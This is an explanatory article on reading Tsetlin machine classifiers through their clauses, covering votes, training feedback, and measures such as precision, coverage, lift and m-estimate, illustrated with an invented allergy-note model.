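# Reading a rule-based classifier through its most precise and most general clauses

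## What is a clause, and how do many clauses make one classifier?

A rule-based classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes by checking them against short conditions, such as whether a medical note contains both the word "rash" and the word "penicillin". Decision trees and decision lists are older examples. *The Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, 2018) introduced a newer one, which learns hundreds or thousands of conditions from labelled examples and combines their votes. Hardly anyone reads thousands of conditions, so people who want to know what such a model has learned tend to read only the conditions that are most often right and the ones that apply to the most cases. How useful this selection is depends on what a condition is and how the model combines its conditions.

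### Literals, clauses and votes

A Tsetlin machine takes only yes/no features as input. Text is usually encoded as a bag of words, which *Clusters are All You Need* (2026) describes as the most practical encoding for these models. Each word in the vocabulary has one feature, which is true when the word occurs anywhere in the document, so word order is lost. Numbers must also be converted into yes/no features, such as "is the age at least 60?".

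A literal is one of these features or its negation, so five features give ten literals. A clause joins some of the literals with AND. It fires on an input when every literal in it is true, whatever the values of the literals it leaves out. One example is "rash AND reaction AND penicillin", from *Using the Tsetlin Machine to Learn Human-Interpretable Rules for High-Accuracy Text Categorization* (Berge, Granmo and colleagues, 2018). That paper was the first to apply the machine to text, and it used hospital records in some of its tests.

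In the Tsetlin machine literature, a clause is an AND of literals, whereas logicians use the word for an OR of literals. Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, calls an AND of literals a "term" and an OR of literals a "clause", while Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, call the AND a "cube". Usage varies even within single papers. Rivest refers to "conjunctive clauses" in his abstract, and Berge and colleagues describe their formulas as conjunctive normal form (an AND of ORs), although Granmo's original design is in disjunctive normal form (an OR of ANDs).

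Every clause has a polarity: a positive clause votes for the class when it fires, a negative clause votes against it. In Granmo's original machine each vote counts once. Abeyrathna, Granmo and Goodwin (2020), in *Extending the Tsetlin Machine with Integer-Weighted Clauses for Increased Interpretability*, gave each clause a whole-number weight, so that a clause of weight 2 does the work of two identical copies. The vote sum for an input x is then

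v(x) = (total weight of the positive clauses that fire on x) − (total weight of the negative clauses that fire on x).

The model assigns the class when the vote sum is above zero. Papers differ on what happens when the sum is exactly zero. Granmo assigns the class in that case, as do Abeyrathna and colleagues, but Berge and colleagues do not.

With more than two classes there is one vote sum per class, and the highest wins. Many current machines let all classes share a single pool of clauses. Each clause then has a separate weight for each class, and the sign of the weight is the polarity, as Shende, Helin and colleagues (2026), in *Loss-Guided Tsetlin Machines*, set it out. The same clause can therefore be evidence for one class and against another. Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues (2026), in *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep*, trained a four-clause model to spot three consecutive As in a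 five-letter sequence, and one of its clauses has weight 6 for "present" and −5 for "absent". (That model nests its clauses in layers, an extension of the flat form described here.)

### A model of six clauses

An invented model flags medical notes as "allergy" when the vote sum is above 0. Its five features are the words "rash", "penicillin", "reaction", "fever" and "infection", and it has six clauses. The last two columns of the table give the votes on two short notes.

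Note A: "Rash two days after starting penicillin."

Note B: "Throat infection with fever, on penicillin. Rash on chest."

| Clause | Condition | Polarity and weight | Note A | Note B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | rash AND penicillin | for, 1 | +1 | +1 |
| C2 | reaction | for, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C3 | rash AND reaction AND not fever | for, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C4 | not infection | for, 1 | +1 | 0 |
| N1 | infection AND fever | against, 2 | 0 | −2 |
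| N2 | not rash AND not reaction | against, 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Vote sum | | | 2 | −1 |

Note A contains "rash" and "penicillin", so C1 fires. C4 also fires because the note doesn't contain "infection". Neither negative clause fires, because N1 requires two words that the note lacks and N2 requires "rash" to be absent. The vote sum is 2, and the model flags the note.

Note B contains every word except "reaction". C1 fires again and adds 1, but C4 no longer fires, and N1 subtracts 2. The vote sum is −1, so the model does not flag the note. If the doctor had added "possible reaction", C2 would fire too and the sum would be 0. The result would then depend on the tie rule, with no flag under the convention of Berge and colleagues and a flag under Granmo's.

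Negated literals are easy to misread. "Not reaction" is true when the word "reaction" is absent from the note, whether or not the doctor has ruled out a reaction. The note "no reaction to penicillin" therefore makes "reaction" true. C2 and C4 fire, the vote sum is 2, and the model flags the patient even though the doctor wrote that there was no reaction. C4 also fires on every note that omits the word "infection", including one about a broken ankle, so it makes sense only as a small vote combined with those of other clauses. On the ankle note, N2 fires as well and the sum is −1.

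### Three ways of combining rules

The same six conditions would make a different classifier if something other than a vote combined them.

A decision list puts the rules in order, and the first rule that matches determines the output. Rivest defines it as a sequence of condition-output pairs in which the last condition is always true, so its output is the default. He suggests thinking of it as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early. If the six clauses follow the order of the table, with "no allergy" as the default, Note B is classified as an allergy because C1 matches first. If N1 is moved to the top, the same note is classified as no allergy.

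Order also changes what a rule means. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) gives a medical example in which the third rule of a list assigns diabetes to patients above a certain body-mass index and age. The rule applies only to patients who matched neither earlier rule, so its full condition also excludes smokers of 50 or over with a respiratory illness and everyone at risk of depression.

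Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed decision sets as the remedy. The rules in a decision set have no order, and if exactly one rule matches a case, that rule's class is the answer. When no rule matched, they used the most common class in the training data. When several did, they used the rule with the best F1 score, a single number that rewards a rule both for being right and for catching much of its class. These fallbacks settled between 14% and 22% of cases across their datasets. Note B would need a fallback because C1 and N1 both match it. Its class would depend on which of the two rules had scored better in training, which the rules themselves don't show.

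The Tsetlin machine uses a weighted vote. Its clauses have no order and it needs no separate tie-breaking rule, because every clause that fires counts. The threshold also sets the default when no clause fires. On a note that contains only "rash" and "infection", none of the six clauses fires, so the sum is 0 and the model leaves the note unflagged. The drawback is that a firing clause contributes to the decision without necessarily settling it.

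Granmo starts from a simpler design that joins the clauses with OR, so one firing clause is enough to assign the class. He replaces the OR with a sum and a threshold to make the machine more robust to noisy data. In the six-clause model, for example, C4 alone would flag every note without the word "infection" under OR, including notes about broken ankles.

Tree-based models fit the same scheme. Siala and colleagues point out that each path from the root of a decision tree to a leaf is a rule, and that exactly one of these rules fires on any input. In a random forest or a set of boosted trees, one rule fires per tree, and the model combines their answers. These models are rule ensembles. Several rules act on each case at once, as in the Tsetlin machine, and this is the shared feature that matters most for reading clauses.

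### How a Tsetlin machine learns its clauses

Training determines which literals each clause contains. Each clause has one Tsetlin automaton per literal, a simple counter that M. L. Tsetlin devised in the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. In the version that Berge and colleagues illustrate, the counter runs from 1 to 200, and the clause includes the literal when the counter is above 100. A reward moves the counter away from the middle and a penalty moves it towards the middle, so a literal whose counter is at 100 joins the clause after one penalty. The six-clause model would need ten automata per clause. On the hospital records, which had 38,876 features, each clause needed 77,752 automata.

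The machine works through labelled examples one at a time and gives two kinds of feedback. For a positive clause they run as follows.

Type I feedback comes from examples that belong to the class. If the clause fires on the example, the algorithm pushes literals that are true there towards inclusion with probability (s − 1)/s, and literals that are false there towards exclusion with probability 1/s. If the clause does not fire, the algorithm pushes all literals towards exclusion with probability 1/s. The user sets s, and at s = 10 these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1. On its own, the push towards inclusion would make the clause memorise a single document word by word. The push towards exclusion counters this whenever the clause fails to match a document of the class, so the clause settles on a combination of literals that recurs often enough for the two to balance. A larger s gives longer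 and more specific clauses.

Type II feedback applies when a clause fires on an example outside the class. The algorithm moves each literal that is false on that example and not yet in the clause one step towards inclusion. As soon as one of these literals crosses the midpoint and is included, the clause stops firing on that example, because a single false literal makes the whole AND false.

For negative clauses the two kinds of feedback swap places.

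Berge and colleagues give an example from their allergy task. A clause starts as "reacts". A note from an allergic patient contains "reacts to Voltaren" (a painkiller), Type I feedback moves the counter for "Voltaren" from 100 to 101, and the clause becomes "reacts AND Voltaren". A later note from a patient without an allergy contains both words, so the clause fires wrongly. That note also contains the word "not", so Type II feedback adds the literal that requires "not" to be absent, and the clause becomes "reacts AND Voltaren AND not 'not'". The last literal looks peculiar to a human reader. It is a crude stand-in for grammar, and training added it because it was enough to remove one error.

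A further setting, T, keeps the clauses from all learning the same common pattern. For an example that belongs to the class, each clause receives feedback with probability (T − v)/2T, where v is the vote sum limited to the range −T to T. With T = 4, this probability is one half at a vote sum of 0, one quarter at 2, and zero at 4. Once the vote sum for such an example reaches T, the example produces no more feedback, which leaves other clauses free to learn other patterns. For an example outside the class, the probability is (T + v)/2T.

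The same feedback also sets the clause weights. In Abeyrathna and colleagues' scheme, a clause gains weight when it fires on an example of its own side and receives Type I feedback, and loses weight when it fires wrongly and receives Type II. They interpret a high weight as a sign that a clause is accurate enough to work fairly independently, and a low weight as a sign that it must be combined with others. Across five datasets, their weighted machines used on average 6.5 times fewer literals than the unweighted version, so there is much less to read.

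This is still the standard method, though not the only one. Shende and colleagues replaced the (T − v)/2T rule with an explicit loss function, a formula that scores how bad a prediction is. For each clause, their algorithm calculates how the loss would change if the clause's output flipped, and gives feedback accordingly. The automata and the form of the clauses don't change, so the clauses can be read the same way.

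The vote sum is also somewhat useful as a measure of confidence. In *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine*, Helin, Jiao and colleagues (2025) calculated that the two kinds of feedback balance for a given input when the vote sum is v = T(2P − 1), where P is the probability that the input belongs to the class. At T = 2000, an input that belongs to the class 90% of the time should settle near 1600, and in simulations with known amounts of noise it roughly did. The formula was less accurate on real data. Shende and colleagues used it to convert votes into probabilities for film reviews and measured a calibration error, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, of about 0.09 under standard training. Their loss-based version, which uses a different conversion formula, reduced the error to about 0.014.

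### Describing the model or explaining one prediction

A local interpretation uses the clauses to explain one prediction. For Note B, the explanation is that C1 voted for allergy and N1 voted against it with twice the weight. A global interpretation describes what the model has learned overall, and for the six-clause model it can be the table itself.

Printing everything works very well for small models. Thambawita, Halvorsen and Granmo (2026), in *torchtsetlin*, demonstrate their software on a problem with 12 features, only two of which matter. The answer is yes when exactly one of those two is true. Although 40% of the training labels were wrong, the machine recovered the pattern, and the software printed it as "IF x0 AND NOT x1 THEN 1", along with the same rule with x0 and x1 swapped. Few other kinds of model can be written out so plainly. This is most appealing in fields such as medicine,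 where, as Berge and colleagues note, people expect doctors and nurses to justify their decisions and may reasonably expect the same of software.

Realistic models have many more clauses. Shende and colleagues used 10,000 for film reviews and 80,000 for photographs of faces. In *Closed-Form Expressions for Global and Local Interpretation of Tsetlin Machines*, Blakely and Granmo (2020) observed that inspecting clauses one by one does not necessarily scale to such numbers, and proposed summarizing the model by feature instead. A feature's score is the number of positive clauses that include it divided by the total number of clauses, and its negation is scored separately. In the six-clause model, "rash" and "reaction" each score 2/6, while "penicillin", "not fever" and "not infection" each score 1/6.

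Feature scores are compact and scale to any number of clauses, but they don't show how features combine. From the scores alone, a reader can't tell that "penicillin" counts towards an allergy only when "rash" is also present, or that "reaction" counts by itself. Clauses capture this, which is the main reason to list whole clauses rather than features. A readable list has room for perhaps a dozen clauses, usually chosen by precision (the share of the cases a clause fires on that it gets right) and coverage (the share of all cases it fires on).

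## How are precision and generality measured?

Suppose hospital staff have read 1,000 notes and labelled 200 of them as allergy notes. Any clause divides the notes into four groups, according to whether it fires on the note and whether the note is an allergy note. C1, "rash AND penicillin", fires on 40 notes, 38 of which are allergy notes.

| | Allergy | Not allergy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
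| C1 fires | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| C1 does not fire | 162 | 798 | 960 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Fürnkranz and Flach (2005), in *ROC ’n’ Rule Learning*, write p for the examples a clause fires on correctly, n for the examples it fires on wrongly, and P and N for all the examples inside and outside the class. For C1, p = 38, n = 2, P = 200 and N = 800. The basic measures are ratios of these counts:

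- Precision = p / (p + n), the share of the clause's firings that are correct. For C1 it is 38/40 = 0.95.
- Coverage = (p + n) / (P + N), the share of all examples the clause fires on. For C1 it is 40/1,000 = 0.04.
- Recall = p / P, the share of the class the clause fires on. For C1 it is 38/200 = 0.19.
- Lift = precision / base rate, where the base rate is P / (P + N). For C1 it is 0.95/0.20 = 4.75, so a note that sets off C1 is 4.75 times as likely as an average note to be an allergy note.

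The two classes swap roles for a negative clause. The clause is correct when it fires on a note that is not an allergy note, so P is 800 and the base rate is 0.80.

| Clause | Fires on | Correct | Precision | Coverage | Recall | Lift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1: rash AND penicillin | 40 | 38 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 4.75 |
| C2: reaction | 300 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 2.50 |
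| C3: rash AND reaction AND not fever | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 5.00 |
| C4: not infection | 700 | 161 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| N1: infection AND fever | 200 | 196 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.23 |
| N2: not rash AND not reaction | 660 | 640 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.21 |

Precision means little without the base rate. C4 has the widest coverage of the six clauses, but 23% of the notes it fires on are allergy notes, compared with 20% of all notes, so its firing is hardly any evidence of an allergy. C2 has a precision of only 0.50, but the notes it fires on are 2.5 times as likely as the average note to be allergy notes. N1 has a precision of 0.98, but a clause that voted against allergy on every note would reach 0.80. Lift, which is precision divided by the base rate, can't exceed 5 for the positive clauses or 1.25 for the negative ones, because its maximum is 1 divided by the base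 rate. It is therefore only useful for comparing clauses of the same polarity.

Recall has a similar weakness. It equals coverage times lift, so a clause can have high recall just by firing often. C4 fires on 81% of the allergy notes, but a clause that fired on a random 70% of all notes would fire on about 70% of the allergy notes.

Precision also depends on the mix of cases in the data. If someone kept all 200 allergy notes and a random 200 of the others, C2 would still fire on 75% of the allergy notes and about 19% of the rest, but its precision would rise from 0.50 to 0.80. Granmo's multi-class Tsetlin machine draws half of its training examples from the class being learned, so a clause can be right far more often during training than on the original data.

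### The same names for different quantities

Papers use these names inconsistently. Obregon (2026) points out in *RCProb* that precision is also called "rule accuracy" and, in association rule mining (the search for items that tend to occur together), "confidence". *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (2026) calls it "accuracy", a word that more often describes a whole classifier.

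The meaning of "coverage" varies even more. Obregon uses it for the share of all examples that a rule fires on, which is 0.30 for C2. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, use it for the raw count, which is 300. *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* (2026), a work on models of chemical reactions, uses it for the share of positive examples only, or recall, which is 0.75. Sirocchi and Verda (2025), in *Enhancing interpretability of rule-based classifiers through feature graphs*, call recall "covering" and use "error" for n/N, the share of the other class that a rule fires on. C2 has an error of only 0.19 in this sense, although half of its firings are wrong.

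Fürnkranz and Flach define support as p / (P + N). Only correct firings count toward it, so C2's support is 0.15.

### Two senses of "more general"

A clause is logically more general than another when its literals are some, but not all, of the other's. C2 ("reaction") is logically more general than C3 ("rash AND reaction AND not fever"), so it fires on every note that C3 does, whether in these 1,000 or any others.

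A clause is empirically more general than another when it fires on more of the data at hand. C1 is empirically more general than C3 because it fires on 40 notes and C3 fires on 6. But C1 isn't logically more general, because C3 fires on a note with "rash" and "reaction" but neither "penicillin" nor "fever", and C1 doesn't. In a hospital whose doctors write "amoxicillin" rather than "penicillin", C3 could easily fire more often than C1.

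Literal counts can't replace measured coverage when comparing two clauses, unless one clause's literals include all of the other's. For example, N2 has two literals and fires on 660 notes, while C2 has one and fires on 300. Most words are missing from most documents, so a clause made of negated literals can be long and still fire on almost all of them.

Adding a literal to a clause can never raise its coverage, because examples must then meet one more condition, but it can raise or lower precision. In the table, C4 fires on the 700 notes without the word "infection". Of the remaining 300 notes, which contain the word, 39 are allergy notes, so "infection" as a clause for allergy would have a precision of 0.13. Adding "fever" gives the condition of N1, which matches 200 notes, 4 of them allergy notes, and precision falls to 0.02. Adding "not fever" instead matches the other 100 notes, 35 of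 them allergy notes, and precision rises to 0.35.

The same thing happens with any literal added to a clause. The literal and its negation split the notes that the shorter clause matches into two groups, and the shorter clause's precision is the average of the two groups' precisions, weighted by size. Unless the groups have equal precision, adding one of the two literals raises the precision and adding the other lowers it.

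Adding the right literal can therefore nearly always make a clause more precise and less general. Fürnkranz and Flach note that a learner can keep adding conditions until a rule fires on one example of the class and nothing else, which gives it a precision of 1. C3 is close to this extreme. It fires on only six examples, and the fact that all six belong to the class could easily be luck.

In a decision list, each rule applies only to examples that no earlier rule has matched. Obregon therefore measures a rule's precision on only those examples, using held-out data (examples kept back from training). If N1's condition came first in a list, a later rule "infection" would apply only to the 100 notes without "fever", and its precision for allergy would be 0.35 instead of 0.13. Tsetlin machine clauses have no order, so every firing counts toward a clause's precision.

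### Scores that combine precision and coverage

Among the positive clauses, C3 has the highest precision and C4 has the highest coverage. Both are nearly useless, because C3 hardly ever fires and C4 hardly discriminates between classes. Rule learners have therefore long used scores that combine precision and coverage.

The Laplace estimate is (p + 1) / (p + n + 2). It adds one imaginary correct firing and one imaginary wrong one, which changes the result a lot for a clause with six firings and very little for a clause with hundreds. C3 drops from 1.00 to 7/8, or 0.88, while C1 drops only from 0.95 to 39/42, or 0.93, and now ranks first. Some software prints these corrected values without much warning. The rule viewer in *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* has a mode that shows them as percentages, so C3 would appear there as about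 88% although it has never been wrong.

The imaginary firings in the Laplace estimate are half correct and half wrong whatever the base rate, which is generous to a clause for a class that makes up a fifth of the data. The m-estimate uses the base rate b instead:

m-estimate = (p + m·b) / (p + n + m).

It adds m imaginary firings, of which a share b are correct. The user chooses m. At m = 2, C3 scores 0.80.

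Weighted relative accuracy multiplies coverage by the amount by which precision beats the base rate:

weighted relative accuracy = coverage × (precision − b).

The score is easiest to understand as a surplus of allergy notes over what random selection would find. C2 fires on 300 notes, and 300 notes picked at random would contain about 60 allergy notes. C2 finds 150, which is 90 more than expected, so its score is 90 out of 1,000, or 0.090. The surplus is 30 notes for C1, 21 for C4 and about 5 for C3.

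| Clause | Precision | Laplace | m-estimate (m = 22.5) | Weighted relative accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.030 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.090 |
| C3 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.005 |
| C4 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.021 |
| N1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.036 |
| N2 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.112 |

The m-estimate connects the other scores. It equals b + surplus / (p + n + m). At m = 0 this is plain precision. When m is very large, the denominators are nearly equal for all clauses, so only the surplus matters and the ranking is that of weighted relative accuracy, a limit that Fürnkranz and Flach prove. The order of the four positive clauses changes as m grows. C3 leads at m = 0, C1 passes it at about 0.5, C2 passes C3 at about 11 and C1 at 90, and C4 passes C3 at about 200. The best clause is therefore C3, C1 or C2, depending on the value of m, which someone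 has to choose.

In *On the Quest for Optimal Rule Learning Heuristics*, Janssen and Fürnkranz tuned m on 27 public datasets, using a simple learner that grows each rule one condition at a time, always adding the condition with the best score. The best value of m was about 22.5. On 30 further datasets, this setting gave an average accuracy of 78.7%, compared with 76.9% for Laplace, 76.2% for precision and 75.8% for weighted relative accuracy. On the tuning datasets, precision led to rule sets with about 102 conditions on average, and weighted relative accuracy to sets with about 14. Janssen and Fürnkranz conclude that precision and Laplace overfit, meaning they favour rules tailored to quirks of the training data, and that weighted relative accuracy over-generalizes.

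The value 22.5 is not a reliable standard for ranking clauses. When Janssen and Fürnkranz put their tuned m-estimate into CN2, an older rule learner that uses Laplace by default, it did no better than Laplace. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) found that the best m varies between datasets. More importantly, these experiments test scores as guides for building rules. Janssen and Fürnkranz found that favouring correctness over coverage works better, and suggest that this is because a learner can make up for low coverage by adding more rules later. Someone who picks only a dozen finished clauses to read can't do this, so a score that works well for learning may not be suitable for summarizing.

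Some popular scores don't subtract the base rate, so they can rank uninformative clauses above informative ones. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, equals 2p / (p + n + P). C4 scores 0.36 and C1 scores 0.32, but a clause that fired on every note would score 0.33. Sirocchi and Verda score a rule's relevance as recall × (1 − n/N), which gives C4 0.26 and C1 0.19. A clause that fired on a random half of the notes would score 0.25. Weighted relative accuracy would be zero for both of these uninformative clauses.

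A clause's learned weight is related to its precision but doesn't measure it. In *On the Equivalence of the Weighted Tsetlin Machine and the Perceptron*, Sharma, Granmo and Jiao (2022) expect precise clauses to end up with higher weights, because correct firings raise a weight and wrong ones lower it. But the weight changes only when the clause fires, so a clause that rarely fires, like C3, has few chances to gain weight, however precise it is.

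### How the specificity setting changes the clauses

In a Tsetlin machine, the user influences how general the clauses are before anyone ranks them, by choosing the setting s, usually called specificity. Type I feedback pushes towards including a literal with strength (s − 1)/s and towards excluding it with strength 1/s.

The balance point follows from these probabilities. Let r be the recall that a positive clause would have with a particular literal included. Averaged over the examples of the class, the push towards inclusion is r(s − 1)/s and the push towards exclusion is (1 − r)/s. Inclusion wins when r(s − 1) > 1 − r, which simplifies to

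r > 1/s.

Granmo derives the same threshold. Type I feedback keeps adding literals as long as the clause would still fire on more than 1/s of the class. At s = 10, the limit is 10% of the class, or 20 allergy notes in the example. C1 matches 38 notes, well above the limit. C3 matches 6, so Type I feedback alone would sustain it only if s were above 33. *A Tsetlin Machine with Multigranular Clauses* (Gorji, Granmo and colleagues, 2019) compares s to the minimum support in frequent itemset mining, the cutoff below which a pattern is too rare to report.

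The threshold does not depend on whether a literal helps to separate the classes, so a high s can fill clauses with useless conditions. Gorji and colleagues give the example of a pattern "x1 AND NOT x2" that occurs in a quarter of cases. At s = 16 there is room for two more literals, and the machine may learn "x1 AND NOT x2 AND x3 AND x4" instead. It then needs four clauses, one for each combination of x3 and x4, to cover the same cases as the short clause. If x3 and x4 are irrelevant, all four have the same precision as the short clause but on average only a quarter of its coverage. The pattern would then rank much lower by coverage just because of how s was set.

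They solved this by giving every clause its own s, spaced evenly from 2 to 200, so that the machine learns broad and narrow clauses side by side. On artificial data that mixed simple and complicated patterns, both this version and a carefully tuned ordinary machine reached 98.0% accuracy with 500 clauses. On a standard dataset of iris flowers, the mixed version was slightly worse, at 95.0% against 95.7%. Quite different settings of s can evidently produce good accuracy, so a model's accuracy is a poor guide to how general its clauses are.

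Clauses tend to stay above the threshold, but Type II feedback, which responds to wrong firings, adds literals regardless of s and can take a clause below it. Type II feedback is also the part of training that directly targets precision. Granmo's original pseudocode calls s "Precision", but a high s makes clauses longer and less likely to fire. They become more precise only if the added literals happen to exclude examples on which they fire wrongly.

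### True labels or the model's own predictions

All the figures so far compare clauses with the labels hospital staff assigned. One can also calculate the same ratios using the model's predictions instead of the labels. Precision is then the share of a clause's firings on which the model gives the answer the clause votes for, and the base rate is the share of all notes for which the model gives that answer.

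A clause's precision against the labels can be very different from its precision against the model's predictions. When N2 fires, the note contains neither "rash" nor "reaction", so C1, C2 and C3 do not fire. C4 can add at most one vote against N2's two, so the model never flags the note. N2's precision is therefore 1.00 against the predictions, compared with 0.97 against the labels. N1's precision also rises, from 0.98 to 1.00, because C1 and C2 together can only bring the sum back to zero. C2's precision may change the most. The model flags every note containing "reaction" unless the note also contains both "infection" and "fever". If none of C2's 300 notes contained both, its precision would be 1.00 against the predictions but still 0.50 against the labels.

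The note "No reaction to penicillin" shows how such a gap arises. C2 fires on it, and the model wrongly flags it. The note counts as an error when C2 is measured against the labels, but as correct when C2 is measured against the model's predictions, because the model makes the same mistake.

A doctor who wants to know whether the word "reaction" is a good sign of an allergy needs the labels, while an auditor checking how the model treats notes with that word needs the predictions and can calculate the figure on unlabelled notes. The predictions are also the natural target for rules extracted from a different kind of model, such as a neural network. Sirocchi and Verda say that extracted rules can stand in for such a model only if they have high fidelity, meaning they nearly always give the same answers as the model. Obregon warns that even rules that reproduce a model's decisions can have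 probabilities attached that are poor estimates of how often each class occurs.

Measured precision also depends on whether the labels are correct. If someone flipped 40% of the labels at random, a clause that captured the real pattern perfectly would have a measured precision of only about 0.60.

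## How is a listing of clauses made?

There is no agreed way to list clauses, and many published listings are just examples that someone found typical. The procedure below uses the measures already defined to produce two short lists, one of precise clauses and one of general clauses.

1. Choose a class and a polarity. Positive and negative clauses need separate lists because their base rates differ (0.20 and 0.80 in the allergy example).
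2. Drop clauses that never vote, which means empty clauses and clauses of weight 0. Merge clauses that have the same literals and add up their weights.
3. On held-out data, count how often each clause fires and how often it is right.
4. For the first list, discard clauses below a minimum coverage and rank the rest by precision.
5. For the second list, discard clauses below a minimum lift and rank the rest by coverage.
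6. Print each clause with its counts, its weight and all its literals, including the negated ones.

Step 2 can greatly shorten a listing. Abeyrathna and colleagues trained a weighted machine with ten clauses on the records of 250 companies, which rate each company as positive, average or negative on six points such as credibility and competitiveness. All five clauses that voted for bankruptcy were the same, "competitiveness is negative AND competitiveness is not average", with weights of 6, 2, 2, 5 and 6. Of the five clauses that voted against bankruptcy, three were empty and one had weight 0. The last was "competitiveness is not negative", with weight 1. After cleaning, the model has two clauses, with weights of 21 and 1. The literal "not average" is also redundant, since a rating can't be negative and average at once. The model therefore predicts bankruptcy only when a company's competitiveness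 is negative, and it was right on 98% of the training companies and 100% of the test companies.

Empty clauses can make a listing misleading if they are left in. An empty clause fires on every example during training and on none during classification. Software that scores clauses by the training convention would give it a coverage of 1 and put it at the top of the coverage list, although it never votes during classification.

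Step 3 takes little programming because it only compares each clause's output on each example with that example's label. The README for *TMU*, a collection of Tsetlin machine software from CAIR, the University of Agder's AI research centre, lists weighted clauses and a limit on clause length among the software's features. It doesn't mention precision or recall for single clauses, so the code may or may not calculate them.

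### The two lists for the allergy model

Suppose the 1,000 labelled notes are held-out data, which the six-clause model never trained on. With no thresholds, its positive clauses give these lists. Each clause has weight 1, and the counts show correct firings out of all firings.

| Rank | By precision | By coverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C3: rash AND reaction AND not fever (6 of 6) | C4: not infection (161 of 700) |
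| 2 | C1: rash AND penicillin (38 of 40) | C2: reaction (150 of 300) |
| 3 | C2: reaction (150 of 300) | C1: rash AND penicillin (38 of 40) |
| 4 | C4: not infection (161 of 700) | C3: rash AND reaction AND not fever (6 of 6) |

The counts are more useful than the ratios alone. Both "6 of 6" and "600 of 600" give a precision of 1.00, but 600 of 600 is much stronger evidence that a clause is precise.

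The two lists are in exactly opposite orders here, because the more precise a clause is, the less often it fires. A larger model's lists wouldn't be exact opposites, but they would tend to differ in the same way. Each list begins with a nearly useless clause, and the thresholds exist to remove such clauses.

| Minimum coverage | By precision | Minimum lift | By coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
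| none | C3, C1, C2, C4 | none | C4, C2, C1, C3 |
| 0.01 | C1, C2, C4 | 1.2 | C2, C1, C3 |
| 0.05 | C2, C4 | 3 | C1, C3 |
| 0.50 | C4 | 4.8 | C3 |

Any of the four clauses can head either list, depending on the threshold. The mild settings in the second row put C1 first for precision and C2 first for coverage, which seems a sensible description of the model. But the data don't determine that the minimum should be 0.01, so a listing is hard to interpret unless it states its thresholds.

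Among the negative clauses, N1 ("infection AND fever", 196 of 200) has the highest precision and N2 ("not rash AND not reaction", 640 of 660) has the highest coverage. A minimum lift of 1.2 keeps both. A minimum of 1.5 would exclude every possible negative clause, because lift can't exceed 1.25 when the base rate is 0.80. The two polarities therefore need different lift thresholds.

### Selecting without two thresholds

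One alternative is to keep every clause that no other clause beats on both precision and coverage. All four positive clauses meet this condition. The clause "infection AND not fever" would not, because it is right on 35 of 100 notes and C2 is both more precise and more general. For any value of m, the set of kept clauses includes the clause with the highest m-estimate among those that beat the base rate.

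Selection by dominance has two weaknesses. It keeps extremes such as C3 and C4, and it ignores which notes a clause fires on. "Infection AND not fever" is dropped because C2 dominates it, even if most of its 35 allergy notes lack the word "reaction" and C2 therefore does not fire on them.

Overlap between clauses is a serious problem in real Tsetlin machines because training encourages it. Gorji and colleagues describe the voting target T as stimulating up to T clauses to fire on each input. With T = 25, a common pattern may have two dozen clauses that differ only in a literal or two. Merging exact duplicates doesn't remove these near-duplicates, so a list of the twelve most precise clauses might show twelve versions of one pattern.

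Greedy selection first takes the clause with the widest coverage, then repeatedly adds the clause that fires on the most notes not yet covered. With a minimum lift of 1.2, C2 comes first with 300 notes. Suppose that 10 of C1's 40 notes contain "reaction" and that all 10 are allergy notes. C1 then adds 30 notes, and the two clauses together fire on 330 notes, including 178 of the 200 allergy notes. Every note C3 fires on contains "reaction", so C3 adds nothing and the list stops at two clauses.

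This choice affects only the display. C1 still votes on all 40 of its notes in the model, so its printed precision should be calculated from all 40. The minimum lift also matters more than before, because without it C4 would come first with 700 notes, and C2 could add only notes that contain both "reaction" and "infection".

*Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* cites a general result which implies that, for a fixed number of rules, greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest coverage possible with that many rules.

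### Does a high weight mark an accurate clause?

The model already includes a weight for each clause, so ranking clauses by weight needs no labelled data. Abeyrathna and colleagues treat a high weight as a sign of accuracy because correct firings raise a clause's weight and wrong ones lower it. A precise clause can gain enough weight to nearly reach the target T alone. An imprecise clause keeps a low weight and can reach T only in combination with others, and they expect the errors of such clauses to even out across the group.

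The argument is plausible as a tendency, but the target T weakens the link between weight and precision. Sharma and colleagues point out that once a clause's weighted vote reaches T, the machine blocks further feedback from that pattern. Two clauses with precisions of 0.95 and 1.00 could therefore both stop at T. Clauses that fire on the same examples also share the target. If T is 6, a single precise clause can reach a weight of 6, while three copies might stop at 3, 2 and 1.

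The bankruptcy model has five identical clauses, which therefore have the same precision and coverage, but their weights range from 2 to 6. The heaviest clause in the model, with a weight of 7, is empty and never votes. A ranking by weight would start with this clause unless the empty clauses were removed first.

Abeyrathna and colleagues also trained machines with fractional weights on the same data, and those weights vary even more. Each copy of the bankruptcy clause had a weight of 0.0001 in a ten-clause machine, while the same clause had a weight of about 7 in a two-clause machine. Both machines classified 99% of the training companies and 96% of the test companies correctly. A clause's weight evidently depends as much on the other clauses in the machine as on the clause itself.

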